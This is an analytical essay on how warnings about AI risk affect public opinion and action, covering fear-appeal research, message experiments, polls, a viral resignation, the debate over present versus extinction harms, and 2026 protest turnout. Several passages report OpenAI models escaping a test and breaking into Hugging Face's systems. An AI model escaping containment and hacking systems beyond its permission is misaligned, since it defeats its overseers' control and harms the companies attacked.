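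Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined the results of 127 articles with more than 27,000 participants. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behavior combined. This is a modest but worthwhile effect, enough to move a person from the middle of the comparison group to about the 61st percentile. The effect was larger when the message told people what would work. It was also larger when the message asked for something people do once, which *Misinformation lingers in memory* cites to explain why fear might suit vaccination. By that standard, it is better to ask people for a phone call about a bill than for years of activism.

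Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired, which counts against the part of Witte's model that predicts they can. A frightening message seems to be less effective without advice, but not harmful on average. But individual studies have had worse results. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

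Psychologists still disagree about whether fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a dispute that Kok and colleagues revived by arguing that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. The question is hard to settle partly because most studies measure what people think or intend, which is much easier to measure than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, only one of which measured behavior. In that study, people who saw a frightening flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get vaccinated than people who saw a plain one. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) combines 13 experiments on road safety messages. The messages frightened people a great deal but had no statistically significant effect on how they drove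 in the laboratory.

AI is probably a harder case than either. A vaccine protects the person who gets it even if no one else does, but an email about an AI bill helps only if many other people write and the legislator listens. So a person who hears the warning has to believe in other people's efforts as well as her own.

### Experiments on AI messages

In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding request on Manifund, Social Change Lab wrote that "virtually no empirical research exists" on how to mobilize people around AI governance. The group, a British organization that studies protest movements, later ran a trial, which a technology founder describes in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.

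In the trial, published in March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental damage scored highest on the resulting index, at 100. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. Because the top score is exactly 100, the index probably only compares the harms with each other, so a score of 14 does not show that 14% of people would act against extinction.

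More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is encouraging for campaigners, since it shows that many ordinary people will take a small action right after reading about the subject. But the figure covers everyone in the trial, and doesn't show whether the people who read about extinction signed less often than the rest, or how many would have signed without reading anything. Participants also saw the petition just after spending time on the topic, which rarely happens to someone scrolling through the news.

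Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial, but it may not have caused the action. People who already distrusted technology companies may have been both angrier and more willing to sign.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about extinction by a different method. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst. Even among people aged 18 to 24, who liked the extinction messages more than most people did, they ranked fourth of six.

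This method ranks messages well but is bad at showing whether any of them works, since one of the 18 would come first and another last whether all of them worked or none did. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people act, but they recorded only choices on a screen. Their focus groups suggest that the gap between choosing and acting matters, because participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely linked the risk with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

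People are also poor judges of what will move them. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field experiment in which researchers worked with the protest group Extinction Rebellion UK. They showed advertisements for local climate events to more than 350,000 Facebook users. Urgent instructions got more clicks than polite invitations, although people said they preferred the polite ones. (A click is still a long way from turning up.)

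Trippenbach and colleagues work for organizations that try to influence the public or policy on AI, so they have a practical interest in finding a message that works. They suggest that warnings about extinction might not work because people push away thoughts of their own death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives.

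Nuclear war is the obvious counterexample, since it also threatened everyone and people did protest against it. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the public had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That's a reasonable answer, but it implies that warnings about AI could become more persuasive as people see more of what AI can do, such as when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face nine months after their survey.

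An experiment on storytelling also suggests that the problem is partly how researchers describe the danger. In a study led by Tabi Ward and summarized in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about an AI harm, such as a deepfake or a biased face recognition system. Half the stories followed one victim, and the other half gave statistics about the same harm. Both kinds raised concern, but the stories with a victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story was about somebody poisoned by a nerve agent that an AI had designed, although it was the only one not based on real news. So a danger can be vivid before it has happened, but it seems to need a person in the story, which makes it harder to write a vivid warning about a threat to all 8 billion people.

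Campaigners may be able to warn about both present and future harms. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, tested messages in July and August 2026 on separate focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It recommends starting with problems people already have, such as lost jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moving on to the Hugging Face break-in, and only after that to future catastrophes. This is weak evidence, because focus groups are small and consultants sell advice, but it fits the results of the larger studies.

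Messages can also push opinion the other way. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative accounts of AI's effects on the environment. People who read the positive account became more optimistic and supported regulation less and AI subsidies more. Researchers who warn the public are therefore competing with companies that can pay to promote positive accounts.

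A longer argument can change minds, at least in an interested audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people before and after a March 2026 talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development ends in extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and nobody raised it.

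The speaker, Nate Soares, was one of the study's two authors. The study had no comparison group, and some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to him for an hour. The result for experts is tiny but agrees with *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), in which AI experts read articles about safety. Their concern rose slightly, but the rise could be due to chance. People who already know the arguments have presumably made up their minds.

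Very few studies of AI warnings measure behavior. Of the experiments described here, only Social Change Lab's counted a real political act, and that act took little effort. The others show how to make people more concerned, or which message they like best. None of the experiments tested whether a warning leads people to join a group and still be in it six months later.

### Worried, but about what?

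Many Americans are concerned about AI, but concern alone has not made them very active. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) surveyed 2,140 adults in late September and found that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans said it was too fast. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the same month, 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

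These answers are opinions, and they don't show whether people act. A woman who tells a pollster that she is concerned about human survival may call her senator every week, or she may never have thought about it before the poll. To find out how many people act, pollsters would have to ask what people have done in the past year, as they already do for voting and charitable giving.

People can also be concerned about AI but care more about other problems. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, says in the university's release that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. According to CBS News' *Will AI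 harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. People who call for an indefinite ban are therefore asking for more than many worried people want.

People may also doubt that acting would help. In an AP-NORC poll, 39% said they trusted neither party to handle AI, far more than chose either party. Someone who thinks no politician can be trusted with AI has little reason to expect that calling one would help. This is only indirect evidence, since a person can distrust politicians in general and still think her own representative responds to pressure.

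Poll results about losing control of AI depend heavily on the question. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the Seismic Foundation as showing that public concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues also use the foundation's research, but they write that concern has held steady at around 60%. These figures almost certainly come from different questions, so neither is a safe basis for claiming that warnings have failed.

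Americans are dividing along political lines over the risks of AI. As recently as March 2026, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues wrote that AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was still 44% among conservatives. That month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Something made liberals more worried between 2023 and 2026 but not conservatives, which is a problem for anyone who needs votes from both parties for a treaty.

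### Why did Jacob Coxon's warning spread?

Coxon's resignation posts passed 100 million views within days. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares them with posts about two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got roughly 1 million in 48 hours. Leike and Sharma had both led teams, whereas Coxon was a researcher few people had heard of.

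General worry about AI can't explain why the public shared Coxon's posts but ignored Sharma, because people were about as worried both times. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held this view in a survey that began on February 17, in the same month as Sharma's resignation. AP-NORC's figure after Coxon's posts was practically the same, although the two aren't strictly comparable because Pew also reports a "not sure" answer.

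One change since February was an alarming incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked another company. A reader who might earlier have dismissed talk of losing control had now seen a small example of it.

Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger about data centers. Three trackers found that American opinion turned against data centers in February and March 2026. By September, at least 71% of people in polls by Gallup and by the Economist and YouGov opposed a data center in their area, and 77% told Reuters and Ipsos that they were worried about electricity rates. Somebody who was angry about a power bill could share an attack on AI companies without believing that AI would kill anyone. If many people did so, the number of views is a poor measure of how many accepted the warning.

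Neither explanation is sufficient, because the "Pacing the Frontier" statement also appeared after the break-in and after opinion had turned against data centers, in late July. By Lichtenberg's account, it drew nothing like the immediate bipartisan response that Coxon did. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's posts.

The statement was a carefully worded request to the government, signed by many people. Coxon was one person who had quit his job and accused two famous companies of gambling with people's lives. Ward's experiment suggests why that might hold people's attention better, though Coxon was a witness and not a victim. His colleagues then confirmed much of what he said. Besides Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, Lichtenberg quotes Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, who called the account "broadly accurate". A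 company can dismiss one unhappy former employee more easily than several current ones. But they were responding to posts that people had already noticed, so their support better explains why the story grew than why it started.

It may also have been partly luck. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. A related idea is the information cascade, which can happen when two new cafés open on the same street. The first few customers happen to pick the one on the left, and everybody who comes later sees people inside and follows them, even those who had heard that the other one was better. The café on the left fills up, although only the first few customers made up their own minds.

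Small differences in how often people share something can have an enormous effect on how far it spreads. Suppose a post starts with 500,000 views, and each view leads on average to *r* further views when people repost it. The total is then 500,000 / (1 − *r*), as long as *r* is below 1. The numbers are invented, but they give totals close to the real ones:

| Further views from each view | Total views |
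|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 million |
| 0.92 | 6.25 million |
| 0.995 | 100 million |

The third post is only about 8% more likely than the second to bring in another view, but it ends up with 16 times as many views. So the difference between Leike and Coxon need not have one big cause. The break-in, the power bills and the colleagues' support could each have added a few percent, and chance could explain the rest. There are too few cases to work out how much each contributed.

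Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can spread a true claim as well as a false one. The strength of the evidence depends on how many of the people repeating the claim have knowledge of their own. Hubinger, Marks and Benton work on the problem, so their agreement adds some evidence, but another 10 million views would add none. Lichtenberg also writes of more than 100 million accounts, which is too high because X can count several views from the same person.

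Reaching more people doesn't necessarily lead more of them to act, either. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* reports on research that found outrage helped petitions spread but didn't bring them more signatures. Colin Leach, one of the researchers, was surprised, because more attention usually means more signatures. Perhaps people who share something in anger feel that they have already done their part. The petition result is a little at odds with Social Change Lab's finding about anger, but both could be true if anger makes people act when somebody hands them a petition, while people who see an angry post mostly just share it.

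### Does campaigning cost scientists trust?

Some researchers stay out of politics because they fear that the public will stop believing their science. Good experiments have tested whether this happens, although the best known are about climate change and COVID-19.

Kotcher and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, showed 1,235 Americans a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. In some versions he only reported a finding. In others he urged people to act on climate change, or argued for a particular policy. His credibility suffered only when he called for building more nuclear power plants. It did not suffer measurably when he called for limiting emissions from coal plants, an equally specific policy. So scientists don't seem to lose credibility just for taking a position, but they may lose it for taking certain positions.

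Taking sides between parties is riskier. Before the 2020 US presidential election, the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden. Zhang (2023), in *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise during COVID-19*, told some Americans about the endorsement and gave others something unrelated to read. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted the journal much less and scientists in general somewhat less. The experiment also measured behavior, and these Trump supporters were less likely to ask for *Nature*'s articles on vaccines when offered them. Biden supporters' trust barely changed, and the endorsement seems to have won Biden no support.

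Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries for *Trust in Scientists and Their Role in Society across 68 Countries*, the largest international survey on the subject. Most people trusted scientists at least moderately. About 83% thought scientists should communicate with the public, but only about half wanted them more involved in making policy. This suggests that people are more willing to let scientists warn the public than tell governments what to do.

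These results suggest that an AI researcher should be able to say that models have escaped from tests without losing much credibility. Demanding a ban on superintelligence carries the kind of risk that Kotcher's scientist took by advocating nuclear power, though nobody knows yet whether people will react to a ban as they did to nuclear power or as they did to limits on coal. A researcher who tells people to vote for the Democrats because of AI would probably lose half the audience, and YouGov's figures suggest that this half already needs the most persuading.

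None of the three studies tested a warning from someone who might profit if people believed it. Unlike climate scientists, who seldom own shares in the oil companies they criticize, AI researchers often own shares in the companies whose products they say are dangerous.

### Are the warnings marketing?

People who already distrust AI companies can easily dismiss a warning from inside one as marketing, because saying that a product could end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. In the Seismic Foundation's survey, 42% of respondents thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

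It is reasonable to suspect a sales pitch when a chief executive describes the danger, calls his own company the careful one and keeps selling its product. That suspicion fits other speakers badly. Hinton has left Google, and Coxon suggested a ban on improving the product, which a salesman would be unlikely to request. It helps to consider what a speaker is asking for and whether the company would earn more or less if it happened.

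A warning can also work as advertising even if nobody planned it. Some investors who hear that AI could kill everyone will want to buy shares in AI companies, however sincere the speaker is. So evidence that the warnings help companies raise money wouldn't show that the researchers are lying.

Coxon tried to answer the suspicion of insincerity by giving up shares that were about to become his. An invented example shows how much this kind of sacrifice could persuade a skeptic. The skeptic thinks there is a 50% chance that a researcher who warns of catastrophe believes the warning, and that one in ten sincere researchers would give up a fortune over it, compared with one in a hundred insincere ones. If the researcher then gives up the money, the skeptic should raise the 50% to about 91%, because ten of every 11 researchers who do so would be sincere.

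But if the researcher keeps the job and the shares, a 50% estimate that they are sincere should fall only to about 48%. Most sincere people keep theirs too, because they have children and mortgages or think they can do more good by staying. So the fact that Marks and Hubinger still work at Anthropic doesn't show that they are insincere.

A sincere researcher can still be wrong, so it is better to have evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The people at Hugging Face could see that a model had broken into their systems without trusting OpenAI's researchers or knowing what shares they owned.

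## Do warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Even a sincere and accurate warning of extinction could do damage if it led people to neglect harms that are already happening. Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender made this objection in March 2023, days after the open letter calling for a six-month pause. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", their 2021 paper with two colleagues on the dangers of large language models. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, published their reply.

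Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. But they thought the letter drew attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms that AI companies were already causing: exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, one of the statement's four writers, called ignoring such harms "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

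Their complaint is about blame as well as attention. Someone who imagines that a program acts on its own will ask how to control it, and may forget to ask who built it and who decided to use it. They wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, later made the case at book length in *The AI Con* (2025). The book begins with a US Senate forum in late 2023, where Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI kills us all. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna contrast this with the cases of two Black residents of Detroit. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because face recognition software had wrongly matched his driver's license photo to a video of a theft. In February 2023 police held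 Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours after a similar false match, and she began having contractions in custody.

Bender and Hanna call talk of p(doom) "a ruse" that keeps people too distracted to notice daily harms. They argue that it also makes AI companies look powerful and lets politicians imagine themselves as heroes. "Ruse" implies an intent to deceive, which is hard to believe of Hinton or Bengio. But even sincere warnings can distract, because a senator who spends the afternoon on p(doom) has less time to consider harms such as false arrests.

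### What do Bender and Hanna ask people to do?

Bender and Hanna reject the appeals of people who fear extinction, but they make an appeal of their own. Their reasoning, with the third step supplied, is:

1. Companies use the name "AI" for many different kinds of automation, from sorting photos to setting bail, which makes each one seem more intelligent than it is.
2. People who believe in this intelligence accept the programs in places where mistakes ruin lives.
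3. The companies depend on this acceptance, because they can't profit from products that nobody will use, buy or permit.
4. People can withhold it, so the spread of these products isn't inevitable.
5. Anyone who is in a position to resist therefore ought to.

The last step comes from the end of the book, as Mulvihill (2026) summarizes it in *CBR*. It describes an imperfect duty with a sensible exemption, since a worker whose boss requires a chatbot may not be able to refuse to use it.

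In *Beyond the Hype*, Bender and Hanna suggest that individuals refuse to use AI systems and ask what a product automates, how it was evaluated and why it is being sold. They also recommend ridicule, such as making fun of a friend who posts AI-generated artwork, which the book calls "cheap and tacky". Together, people can press for regulation and for labor contracts that keep workers in control of their jobs. Mulvihill lists three principles that the book offers governments: enforce existing laws without exempting AI, ban unacceptable uses outright, and make companies prove that their products aren't harmful.

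The third step is true of a chatbot subscription, but much less so of police software. Williams couldn't opt out of the search that matched his photo, and teasing a friend about a picture doesn't help him. Ridicule may also lose the friend as an ally. Organizing is more promising. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike, partly because they feared that studios would have chatbots draft scripts and then pay writers the lower rate for rewriting them. The studios couldn't easily replace the writers because they all stopped working at the same time.

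The book's weakest part is its account of what AI can do. Bender and Hanna describe chatbots as a parlor trick that works because readers imagine a mind behind the text. Since they finished writing in late 2024, AI has won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face. Neither feat depended on anyone imagining a mind. But the case for Williams holds even if AI is capable, because police can misuse a capable program too, and may trust it more.

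They also object on climate grounds. Eye magazine quotes their view that people who worry about humanity's future ought to be working to cut carbon emissions, but instead there is a "mad dash" toward larger models that use more energy. This is a fair complaint about a company that warns of extinction while building such models, but it doesn't apply well to David Krueger, because his proposed moratorium would stop companies from building them.

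The two appeals differ in these ways:

| | Appeals about present harms | Appeals about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | Particular people now, such as Williams, underpaid workers and artists | Everyone, at some point in the future |
| Who is to blame | Companies that build the systems, and the police, employers and agencies that use them | Companies that race toward superintelligence, and governments that let them |
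| What counts as success | Fewer false arrests, better contracts, companies that disclose their data and answer for their products | Nobody builds a superintelligence that people can't control |

Success against present harms is easier to recognize than success in preventing extinction. A city can count false arrests before and after it changes its rules, but if superintelligence has killed nobody by 2040, people will still disagree about whether the campaign to prevent extinction was necessary.

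### Do the two concerns compete?

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues restate the distraction charge as a claim that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms through four effects. According to this argument, such talk attracts hype and investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write bills about future systems.

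They reply that investment did soar, but that ChatGPT explains this more simply. ChatGPT's success would also explain why more people began to worry about extinction, so investment and worry could have risen together without either causing the other. More investment also need not mean less work on present harms, since some of the money could pay for that work. The executives did sign the 2023 extinction statement, but so did many academics and others who had nothing to sell.

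Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, so he isn't neutral in this dispute. A lack of evidence that warnings distract people also doesn't show that they don't. But the critics claim that the warnings cause distraction, and it is reasonable to ask them to support that claim.

Another reply is that both kinds of harm come from the same companies and some rules would reduce both. Gebru and colleagues want companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, and to answer for what their products do. These measures could also help a regulator who worries about extinction. Some people have both concerns, including Bengio, who worked on discrimination by AI before he warned of catastrophe. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concern about one danger usually adds to concern about others.

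Measures that reduce the risk of extinction don't always reduce present harms. A law that let only three licensed companies train powerful models might lower the risk of extinction, but it would concentrate power further, which is one of the harms on Gebru's list. Lazar and colleagues accept that extreme risks belong in the discussion but don't want them to dominate it. They ask why anyone should trust us to handle future AI if we won't do the hard work of handling today's. That is a good reason to start with present harms, even for someone who mainly fears extinction, provided there is time to address both.

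Much of the disagreement is about whether the total attention paid to AI is fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legislature spends ten hours a year on AI, all on present harms, until warnings of extinction persuade it to spend half its AI time on extinction. Present harms lose five hours if the total stays at ten, break even if it doubles to 20, and gain five if it rises to 30. So even if critics are right that extinction takes up a growing share of the debate, that doesn't show that anyone harmed today gets less help.

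### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second.

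Participants in three groups read five headlines, each with a short introduction. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten the texts from real news stories in the style of The New York Times so that only the topic would differ between groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The third study included all three ratings.

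The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The same headlines changed people's ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group, as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier result | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
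| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| Their impact would be large (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, but it is the furthest from zero. It narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and it didn't reappear in the third study, which had 4,800 participants. Based on that study, the true effect on this rating is probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. That makes a large distracting effect unlikely, at least for Americans who have just read a few headlines. Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which describes the results better than the flat denial in their title.

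They also found that people in the third study thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Gilardi concludes that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich, where both researchers work.

The experiments are good evidence that ordinary readers don't stop caring about bias when they hear about extinction, but they can't show the effect of years of such headlines. More importantly, participants using a rating scale can give both misinformation and extinction nine out of ten, while senators and foundations have to divide limited time and money between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also treats the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

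### What happened to news coverage, money and laws?

Warnings of extinction haven't dominated news coverage of AI. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to collect 47,731 descriptions of harm from English-language articles about AI published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They sorted the harms into six categories. Societal risks were the most common, followed by risks to legal rights, unsafe content and cognitive risks. Existential risks came fifth, ahead only of environmental ones. But a count of harms doesn't show which stories lawmakers read, or what journalists would have covered if nobody had warned of extinction.

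There is less evidence about funding. If warnings of extinction drew money away from present harms, DAIR and Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, which both work on those harms, should have had trouble raising money after the extinction statement of May 2023. The Ford Foundation had given DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021, and in August 2023 it gave $1.1 million over two. Its support for the League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. Both organizations kept this donor, but they might have received more without the warnings, and two organizations and one donor are too few to settle the question.

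President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, however, three of the four discussions of risk were about subjects related to extinction. The organizers explained that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with present harms. This is a reasonable way to divide the work if those bodies and governments do their part, but someone in Williams's position might want evidence that they do before accepting it.

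### Should campaigners open with extinction?

People who fear extinction disagree about whether to mention it first. Trippenbach and colleagues, whose American message test ranked extinction last, want campaigners to start with jobs and children. They point out that few people searched the internet for "AI extinction" even after the 2023 statement, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. They expect people who mobilize over such harms to create political demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. They also say that campaigners are poor judges of the extinction message because, unlike most people, they were persuaded by it.

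Search figures are weak evidence, since a person can take a warning seriously without searching for it online. Nate Soares and others who prefer to be direct can cite a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, in which 70% agreed with the one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares that poll with its own survey, in which 96% agreed after Soares's talk at Harvard. But the Harvard audience had chosen to come, and it is easy to call something a priority without having to rank it against others. The better evidence for being direct comes from politics. ControlAI speaks openly about extinction, and it has persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to support its campaign. Parliamentarians can spend half an hour with a lobbyist, though, so the same message may not persuade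 voters who read a leaflet for ten seconds.

Whether a campaign should mention extinction also depends on its goal. In focus groups that Engagious ran in the summer of 2026, participants supported six policies, including government testing and a kill switch, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. A campaign for those policies may not need to mention extinction, but a campaign to ban superintelligence almost certainly does, because hardly anyone would support a worldwide ban over a harm such as higher electricity prices.

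People who want to raise the subject need to do more than cite famous people. In the first round, Engagious cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but did not convince conservatives. In the second round, it instead told people about the Hugging Face break-in, which most had never heard of, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

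Gebru and Bender could fairly object to the gentler strategy too. The script that Engagious recommends opens with present problems, then lists six policies for people to support. Only one of these, giving citizens a greater say over data centers, clearly responds to any of those problems. A parent who joined the campaign because of what a chatbot said to her son would end up calling Congress about export controls on chips. Campaigners who open with her problem should ask for something that would help solve it.

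## How many people have acted, and what has it changed?

Campaigners have drawn people to protests both by warning of extinction and by starting with more immediate harms. Their biggest marches in 2026 probably drew between a few hundred and 1,000 people. That is tiny compared with the number of people polls suggest are worried about AI, but only two people came to PauseAI UK's first protest three years earlier.

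### Who marched?

On February 28, PauseAI UK, Pull The Plug and other groups marched from OpenAI's London office to the offices of Google and Meta to demand that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. PauseAI (2026) put the crowd at more than 300. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports that organizers claimed up to 500. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer for the climate group wrote of marching with "thousands of other people". The lowest figure is the most believable, since PauseAI had an incentive to report a bigger crowd.

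San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has had protests more often. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) describes a March protest by a group called Stop the AI Race, which wanted chief executives to commit to a "conditional pause", meaning that each company would stop if the others did. In July, people marched from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Hundreds protest at Open AI, Anthropic offices in San Francisco*). *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) covers a September rally outside a large technology conference.

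KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) describes the local part of a nationwide walkout on October 20. The nonprofit Irreplaceable, launched in August by climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders, organized rallies in 50 US cities and college campuses. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) reports that AI researchers joined other protesters at the company's headquarters on November 19, the day its shares began trading.

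PauseAI UK marched again on November 21, from the BBC's London headquarters to the prime minister's office in Downing Street. Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, reported hundreds of marchers in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*. The Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS reported about 1,000, most of them young, in *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Two weeks later, Pull The Plug led a march along the same route.

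| Date in 2026 | Place | Size | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 28 | London | More than 300 | PauseAI, an organizer |
| March 21 | San Francisco | Dozens | Campbell, local television |
| July 11 | San Francisco | Hundreds | Hunter, local newsroom |
| September 17 | San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez, local television |
| October 20 | San Francisco, as part of a national walkout | About two dozen | KQED, public radio |
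| November 21 | London | Hundreds, or about 1,000 | Anadolu Ajansı; CiudadCCS and Mills |
| December 5 | London | Hundreds | Royle, socialist newspaper; Mills, AI news site |

Except for PauseAI's, these figures are reporters' round numbers, so estimates of growth vary widely. Attendance in London may have risen from 300 in February to 1,000 in November, doubling about every five months, or only from 500 to 600. Attendance in San Francisco did not grow steadily. Two dozen people came to the rally on September 17, nine days after Jacob Coxon's widely shared resignation posts. But the rally was on a Thursday morning and the October walkout was on a Tuesday, which makes their turnouts harder to compare with that of the July march, held on a Saturday.

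The table also includes people who may not have acted because of a scientist's warning of extinction. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* gives misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and environmental damage as reasons to join the December march, and doesn't mention extinction. Some marchers were worried about extinction anyway, since Mills saw placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us".

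### Who signed up or wrote?

Far more people have acted from home. Foot reported that in mid-September, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. Even if only 20,000 signed up, and all 1,000 people at the November march were among them, just one new supporter in 20 marched. Many of the others presumably live far from London, but filling in a form is also much easier than giving up a Saturday.

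ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, reports larger numbers, all of them self-reported. In May 2026 its mailing list had more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain. The British subscribers had sent politicians over 10,000 emails, so at most about one in five had written. In the United States, ControlAI says it has helped people send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. If each person wrote to both their senators and their representative, those messages came from about 65,000 people.

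Local opposition to data centers is much broader, but scattered. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows these disputes, had counted 142 local groups in 24 American states by March 2025, and in polls taken since then, large majorities oppose having a data center nearby. Individual protests can still be small, and Platformer reported that 200 people marched on Virginia's state capital early in 2026.

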